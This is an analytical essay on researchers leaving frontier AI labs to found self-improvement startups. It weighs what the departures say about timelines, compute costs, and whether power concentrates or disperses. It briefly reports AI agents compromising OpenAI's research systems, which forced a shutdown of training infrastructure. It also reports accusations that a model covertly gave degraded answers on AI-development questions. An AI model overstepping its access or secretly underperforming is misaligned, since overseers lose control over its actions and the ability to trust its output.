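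Company shares help to explain why people left Google for Anthropic and OpenAI, but not why anyone left Anthropic to start Mirendil. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that some colleagues were hurrying to join rival laboratories before those companies went public, hoping their shares would make them rich. One employee described "a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs". Mirendil's founders left Anthropic after barely a year, long before its stock market listing, and shares usually vest over several years.

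Selling shares could still make it easier to leave a large laboratory, since someone who no longer needs a salary can take more risks. None of the founders quoted here gives this as a reason, but few people would say so in public.

### Why they didn't stay

The departures could also be evidence that self-improvement is further off. Someone who believed that a large laboratory was about to build self-improving AI would have good reasons to stay, including the computing power, the shares and a part in the result. If those reasons keep enough people from leaving, a wave of departures is less likely when self-improvement is near. For example, if the chance of a wave is 40% when self-improvement is near and 50% when it is not, seeing one would lower the probability that it is near from 20% to about 17%.

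People had the same argument about OpenAI in 2024. Futurism's *Empty Promises* quotes the AI developer Benjamin de Kraker, who asked, if OpenAI was on the verge of AGI, "why do prominent people keep leaving?" By contrast, Windows Central's *A former OpenAI researcher claims the ChatGPT maker could be on the precipice* reports that the company had lost almost half of the team working on how to control very capable AI, and that a former researcher thought they had left because AGI might be close and OpenAI wasn't ready for it. Fortune (2024) names Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as one source of the warnings about these resignations.

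More than two years after the resignations, people still set OpenAI's research priorities, so anyone who took the departures as a sign that AGI was only months away was wrong. At the time, the essayist Gwern described two possibilities. In the gloomier one, OpenAI had already suffered fatal damage that did not yet show. The company's later models are evidence against that possibility.

The founders of the new companies give several reasons for leaving their previous employers. According to The Decoder, Tworek thinks the large companies are all building nearly identical technology. Silver doubts that their main method can go far enough. If they are right, staying would have meant working on an approach that won't succeed. Tian thinks small teams now move faster and lose less time to internal friction.

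Discovery Loop goes further than Tian. GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave* (2026) quotes its hope that "a handful of people" will do research faster and better than "massive teams" do today. If agents make headcount less important, a large laboratory loses one of its main advantages. Google is also supplying computing power for at least the first year, so Dean and his colleagues kept access to its machines when they left.

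These answers are consistent, but they don't require a belief that success is close. A startup needs time to hire people, build its tools and catch up, so its founders have to hope that the large laboratories won't finish first. Jeff Clune of Recursive told Schlak in July that he put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. The Star reports that Richard Socher, his co-founder, has said the company needs years to build what it has in mind. Quoc Le of Discovery Loop concedes that current models are not very good at coming up with new ideas worth trying, and the company expects people and AI to propose ideas together at first.

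Such statements are better evidence than the departures. Once Clune has given figures of 10% and 50%, his starting a company adds very little. Founders seeking investment have a motive to make the technology sound close, so their talk of years suggests that it isn't imminent. But they may just be being cautious, since a company that promises results in twelve months has to produce them.

People who believe that AGI is near don't all make the same choice either. Demis Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand" in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis), which Google published the day Dean left. He gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind but stayed at the company as its chair and as Alphabet's chief scientist. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at the startup Thinking Machines, is more cautious. He says in *AI researchers debate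 how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that progress isn't explosive because researchers still run into too many bottlenecks, and that a model can write far more code than a person but "it doesn't make you 100X more productive."

Far more people have expressed concern about the pace of AI without leaving their jobs. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter Import AI, reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help pace AI progress, more than a hundred times the number of founders in the strict count. Signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than leaving a job, and someone could sign as a precaution without expecting self-improvement soon. But if the 12 departures are treated as inside information, the signers' views deserve some weight too, because they still work at AI companies.

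### What became of earlier startups

Researchers had left large laboratories for ambitious startups well before the current wave. Five of the best-known companies had very different aims:

| Company | What it set out to build | What happened | Key people who went to a large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (2022) | A personal AI assistant | Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024 | Two of the three founders, to Microsoft |
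| Adept (2022) | Agents that operate ordinary software | Amazon hired part of its team in June 2024 | The chief executive and several other founders, to Amazon |
| Character.AI (2021) | Chatbots with distinct personalities | Google licensed its technology in August 2024 | Both founders, back to Google |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Safe superintelligence, with no other products first | It had raised $6 billion by June 2026 | One of the three founders, to Meta |
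| Thinking Machines (2025) | AI that people can adapt to their own needs | It raised $2 billion, then lost senior staff in January 2026 | At least three, back to OpenAI |

At least five people from Character.AI and Thinking Machines returned to the laboratory they had originally left. Founders of the other three startups went to large companies other than their former employers. These departures show that founders can move to a large company whether or not their startup is struggling. They don't show whether self-improvement works, because none of the five startups depended mainly on it.

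Thinking Machines is the closest precedent, because its staff left while it still had plenty of money. Three of them, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI. Zoph wrote the 2016 paper on architecture search with Le, who has since left Google for a startup. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that people were getting "insane packages" to come back. Fortune also suggests that scarce computing may have played a part, since new laboratories don't have the large clusters of established ones. Recursive's contract with Amazon and Discovery Loop's arrangement with Google reduce that problem, but neither stops a rival from offering more money.

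Founders who return to a former employer may not stay either. Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of Character.AI, went back to Google in 2024 and became a co-lead of Gemini. Nolan reports that he left again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI.

A researcher who leaves to found a startup risks much less if a large company is likely to offer a good job later, so more people will leave even when they expect no breakthrough. Given this and the boom in funding, 70% is a more reasonable guess than 50% for the chance of a wave of departures when self-improvement isn't near. With that figure, the departures would raise the estimated chance that self-improvement is near from 20% to only about 22%.

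### Whether the departures change the pace

The departures could affect how soon self-improvement arrives, even if they are weak evidence of the timing. Google is the clearest case, because it lost both technical co-leads of Gemini on the day it named the executive who would build Gemini 4. Nolan reports, however, that Gemini 3.5 Pro had already missed three release deadlines by early August, before Dean's departure could have had any effect. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise coding, and one traced the mistakes to the summer of 2025.

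The delays frustrated staff and therefore helped cause some of the departures. Employees also described 60-hour weeks and burnout, which departures can make worse if the remaining staff have to take on more work. Google has since released Gemini 4, one of the strongest public models, but this is weak evidence that losing the co-leads didn't stop its progress, because Google said it had begun training the model before they left.

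The founders are also a tiny share of Google's researchers. Tech Defused's *Google loses a second AI star in a week as Jumper joins* says DeepMind still employs "thousands" of them. If that means 2,000, the seven founders who came from Google are about 0.35% of them. If each founder contributed as much as 20 ordinary researchers, Google would have lost about 7% of its research effort. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, the rule in *GATE* implies that this would slow progress by only about 3%.

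That estimate could be too low if a few people's decisions determine what everyone else does. Dean and Vinyals made decisions of that kind, and a bad one about Gemini could waste months of work by hundreds of people. But their successor as head of the effort, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has been at DeepMind for 13 years, so Google did not have to start again with an outsider.

Many more researchers leave through ordinary turnover than leave to found startups. Tech Defused reports, without giving a source, that Anthropic's two-year retention rate is 80%, the highest of the frontier laboratories. At that rate, a laboratory with 2,000 researchers would lose about 400 in two years. Moves between rivals probably matter more to Google than the startups do. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in the same week that Shazeer left. Such moves can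 slow Google while speeding up a competitor, so their net effect on the field may be close to zero.

Startups can add to the field's progress by trying what large laboratories neglect. Tian says that large companies tend to follow the same trends and that small ones work on what the large ones have no time for. One more researcher working on a popular method adds little, because others would soon have found much of the same things. That researcher could add more by testing Tworek's continual learning or Clune's open-ended search, even if most such attempts fail.

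In the short run, starting a company takes a lot of time away from research. Discovery Loop's founders had to look for an office, hire a team and rebuild tools that Google already had. Recursive's published results don't yet show that a neglected method works better. If one does work better, the departures could speed up progress by far more than the few per cent by which they may have slowed Google, but probably not for several years.

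## What the departures say about who will hold the most capable AI

A startup that finds a better method won't necessarily end up with the best models. Building a frontier model takes skilled people, good ideas, a lot of compute and, increasingly, strong existing models that do part of the research. A few companies can dominate any one of these without dominating the others. Some well-known people recently left Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and took ideas with them, but the chips and unreleased models stayed behind. Whether the new companies spread capability depends largely on how well they can replace those chips and models.

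### What $650 million buys in training

Suppose Recursive spent all of its $650 million on renting H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts often use as a unit of AI computing. At $2 per chip-hour, with each chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it would get:

($650 million / $2) × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 4.7 × 10^26 operations

That would pay for four training runs of 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that each.

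H100 rental prices have risen over the past year. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts one-year contracts at roughly $1.45 to $2.00 an hour in late 2025 and $2.10 to $2.70 by April 2026, with on-demand chips sold out from February. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) puts the median posted price by November at $3.26 an hour for reserved H100s and $3.92 on demand. The two sources measure prices differently, which may account for part of the rise.

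The assumed speed is optimistic too. It is about 40% of the H100's maximum, whereas Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on a similar chip and less for reinforcement learning. The table shows how much these assumptions matter:

| Chip and price per hour | Share of maximum speed | Operations for $650 million |
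|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.00 | 40% | 4.7 × 10^26 |
| H100 at $3.26 (reserved) | 40% | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| H100 at $3.92 (on demand) | 40% | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| H100 at $3.26 (reserved) | 25% | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| B300 at $5.02 (reserved) | 40% | 4.2 × 10^26 |

The B300, a newer Nvidia chip, nearly restores the original figure because its rated speed is more than twice the H100's and it costs only about 1.5 times as much. But B300s may be hard to get, since Sarı could confirm availability for only 10% of listings. Sarı's index also leaves out privately negotiated contracts, through which a customer of Recursive's size would normally buy.

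### Why most of the compute goes on experiments

A laboratory can't spend its whole budget on final training runs. These runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public, with shares of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on testing ideas at various scales, generating synthetic data and training models that were never released. Some of the money produces no results, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers fix the problem. Much of this spending is hard to avoid, because an idea that fails in a long training run costs far more than one that fails in a small test.

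If Recursive rented reserved H100s and divided its money in the same way, its final runs would get about 3 × 10^25 to 6.5 × 10^25 operations in total. That is enough for less than one large training run instead of four, and the same is true with B300s. Recursive's contract with Amazon is for $410 million, which cuts the figures by about another third.

This is still a serious research budget. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute in a year and Z.ai $216 million, not counting any hardware Z.ai owned. Recursive could match MiniMax's spending for over four years. But Anthropic accuses MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on, and if so, MiniMax may have saved money on experiments.

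Recursive can't come close to matching what the largest laboratories spend on computing. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If half of that goes to research and training, as it did in 2025, OpenAI will spend $650 million on them every nine or ten days. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) (roughly, "Musk on renting out SpaceX's computing"), Anthropic will pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, once all the contracted computing is in place. One month's payment is more than the roughly $2.5 billion that all five companies founded on self-improvement have raised together.

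Anthropic will use much of its rented computing to serve customers rather than to do research, but revenue from those customers helps fund the research. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, argues in The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) that OpenAI's advantage has moved from its research to its users' habits. If she is right, a large laboratory can lose prominent researchers and keep outspending the companies they start.

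### Agents are the affordable part

Running research agents costs far less than training models. If each of Discovery Loop's 43 staff used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher did in October, which was $2,400 a day, the yearly bill would be:

43 × $2,400 × 250 working days ≈ $26 million

This is about 2% of the company's seed round. If all 43 used $7,000 a day, the level OpenAI's top tenth of users passed in August, the total would be $75 million. According to Mink's *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, OpenAI estimates that monitoring agents takes about 20% as much computing as running them. Adding that monitoring would raise the $26 million to $31 million.

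A startup could pay much less by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* finds that the cheapest open-weight model costs about a fifth as much per task as a closed model of comparable ability. That would cut Discovery Loop's bill to around $5 million, as long as its work didn't need the best closed models.

Agent labour is therefore unlikely to hold back a well-funded startup, but the cost of running the experiments that the agents propose might. Small experiments are cheap. Claude Fable 5's best speedrun attempt used about 1,700 processor-hours, worth around $8,000 at Sarı's November price for the H200. Checking whether the same recipe helps a much larger model costs far more. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $226 million on reserved H100s, so a trial at one-hundredth of that size costs about $2.3 million, nearly 300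 times as much as the speedrun.

Dean writes that Discovery Loop already runs experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations". This is more plausible for the number of experiments than for the size of each one.

### Investors and suppliers

The startups need so much computing that they depend on the companies that sell it, and several of those companies have also invested in them. Nvidia has invested in Recursive, Mirendil and Core Automation. AMD's venture arm and Alphabet's GV have also invested in Recursive. Amazon supplies Recursive's cloud computing and plans to develop infrastructure for automated research with it. Discovery Loop relies on Google for computing and on Alphabet for some of its money.

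Nvidia and Amazon benefit from having more AI laboratories, because each new one is a customer. Jason Bennett, who runs Amazon's work with startups, said in the Recursive announcement that self-improving AI creates "a compounding demand for compute". Such investors help people and ideas spread, and part of their money returns to them as payments for chips and cloud services.

Google's interests are more mixed because it builds frontier models itself. Alphabet owns part of Discovery Loop, so it would gain from anything valuable that Dean's team discovers. But Google is also a supplier, and it could slow the company's growth by raising prices or declining to renew its contract. Google's best-known engineers have therefore left without becoming fully independent of it. Nothing public suggests that Google has tried to hinder the company, and Discovery Loop hasn't disclosed the size of Alphabet's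 stake or any rights attached to it.

Large laboratories also rent hardware, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. But they have far more bargaining power than a startup. Anthropic provided almost a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and can cancel its contract at 90 days' notice from early 2027, so SpaceX would risk losing that revenue if it treated Anthropic badly. Amazon would lose very little if Recursive left.

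Some of the startups have government backing. According to Huxiu, Britain's sovereign AI fund invested in Ineffable, and a Shanghai government fund has stakes in three of the four Chinese startups. Public money makes the startups less dependent on their larger rivals, but the sums are too small to buy them comparable computing power.

### Who can use the strongest models

A startup that automates its research with rented models depends on its competitors. Anthropic bars customers from using Claude to build competing services. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also withdrew access to its most powerful Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, after the US government imposed export controls. Newer Fable models have since come out, but a company running experiments on the old ones would have had to stop or switch models.

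That same week, critics accused Anthropic of quietly giving worse answers to questions about AI development. A hidden limit like this would be worse for a startup than an outright refusal, because the startup's researchers might conclude that an idea had failed when the model had tested it poorly.

Open-weight models avoid all these restrictions but are somewhat out of date. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI expected new frontier capabilities to become widely available within a year.

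Even with no restrictions, staff at a large laboratory can use its models before anyone else. Mink argues that early access and large budgets for running agents could together compound a laboratory's lead, but notes that OpenAI's figures don't measure this effect. For a rough estimate using numbers from earlier sections, suppose staff get each model three months before outsiders do. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so insiders' models would be 3.5 points ahead. If each point makes researchers 9% more productive, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, insiders would be about 1.35 times as productive as outsiders. With equal compute and a weight of one half on labour, their research output would be only 1.16 times as high.

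In the same model, compute makes a much larger difference. OpenAI's roughly $25 billion of research compute for 2026 is 38 times what Recursive could buy by spending all its money in one year. With equal labour, that would give OpenAI about six times the output. Early access is therefore an advantage, but at present a small one compared with having more compute.

### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

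The case that self-improvement concentrates power is that a lead in models helps to produce the next lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a frontier company can run more copies of the best models on its own research, so its lead in capability could widen even if its lead in compute stayed the same. Rivals meanwhile copy what they can. One simple way to put the two effects together is:

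next year's lead = this year's lead × (1 + a − c)

Here *a* is the extra progress that each point of lead brings over the year, and *c* is the share of the lead that rivals recover by copying. The lead grows if *a* is larger than *c*.

The earlier figures give a rough value for *a*. A model that is one point better raises productivity by 9%, which raises research output by about 4.4% if compute is fixed. If better algorithms account for half of the frontier's gain of 14 points a year, a one-point lead adds about 0.3 points a year, so rivals would have to recover more than 30% of the lead each year to shrink it. If a point raised productivity by 15%, the level at which Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration would sustain itself, rivals would have to recover more than half. These estimates leave out the leader's advantage in compute, so the true thresholds are higher.

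A rival that can rent the leader's public model falls behind only by the difference between that model and the leader's internal one. Restricting access therefore makes the lead worth more, and it also makes copying harder.

Ideas spread quickly. According to Epoch AI, a small group of academics nearly reproduced DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Once rivals know that something can be done, they know where to put their effort, and a researcher who changes jobs also knows which attempts failed. Ideas can also spread without anyone changing jobs. Huxiu reports that ByteDance, Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) and Alibaba described work on RSI in September 2026.

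A company can also train its model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this narrows a tenfold gap in compute by several times without closing it. Small models can learn only part of what a large one can do. When DeepSeek used its R1 model to train a series of smaller ones, scores on a set of hard science questions fell from 71.5% for R1 to 62.1% for a model with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% for one with 1.5 billion.

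Efficiency gains also lower the cost of entry. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, a model that costs $226 million to train today will cost about $38 million in a year and $6 million in two, so developers with much less money will soon be able to match today's capabilities.

This argument is weaker when applied to the frontier, because large companies benefit from the same gains. If everyone adopts a method that doubles efficiency, a company with ten times as much compute as a rival keeps its tenfold advantage. Large laboratories can also copy small ones. Recursive published the code from its benchmark runs, so Google and OpenAI can use anything good in it on far more chips. Epoch AI adds that large laboratories developed many of the most important recent innovations, including reasoning models, and that they probably have the best researchers because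 they can pay the most.

Epoch AI found that open models stayed a fairly constant distance behind the frontier until spring 2026, which suggests that the two effects roughly cancelled out. But that record mostly predates the period in which METR thinks AI became the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, so it doesn't rule out a later shift in the leaders' favour.

### What OpenAI did with its spare compute

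A large stock of compute also makes a laboratory hard to slow down. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. Together with the fall in Astra's allocation, this implies that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing in the training work that OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. When Dean and Vinyals left Google, it kept all the chips that had been running their projects. A laboratory that loses a team can probably move its compute to other work in a similar way.

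The evidence covers only one week of reinforcement learning at one company. Switching also isn't always possible. On 20 July, after agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran reinforcement learning for all its models. The amount of computing used for this training then fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions. A startup with one main project and one supplier has fewer alternatives than OpenAI had in August, so losing access to a model or a cluster could stop most of its work.

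### Predictions for the next two years

If self-improvement concentrates power, the best internal models should be further ahead of the public ones by the end of 2028, and open-weight models should trail the frontier by more than a year. Laboratories would have more reason to restrict access, because each month of exclusive use would be worth more. They should also take a growing share of the world's chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that most AI compute probably didn't go to frontier AI, which leaves some for startups to rent, but it also thought OpenAI's and Anthropic's share might grow fast. Most startups founded on self-improvement would sell themselves to larger companies or specialise in narrower products.

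If self-improvement disperses power, at least one company founded since 2025 should train a model that matches the most capable models on a broad range of tests, not just a few contests. Other developers should keep gaining access to large laboratories' new methods within months, and open-weight models should stay less than a year behind the most capable models or narrow the gap.

Recent chip rental prices partly favour dispersal. 凤凰网 reports that SpaceX has cut its rates for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, in line with what it charges for large clusters. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, suggests that US curbs on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips may free up computing capacity in America in the short term. This would help American startups at the expense of Chinese ones.

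But EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) quotes Elon Musk saying that rental prices are falling for groups of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters. Musk is selling both, so there is reason for some caution about his account. If he is right, experiments are getting cheaper, but the clusters best suited to very large training runs are not.

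By the end of 2028, new capabilities will most likely be spreading widely some months after they first appear, while only the few companies with the most compute have the newest ones. Startups may well find important methods, because that takes good people and affordable experiments. Turning a method into the most capable model is harder, because a startup would have to keep the method secret while raising the money for a large training run. Otherwise, a rival with 38 times the compute could use it first.
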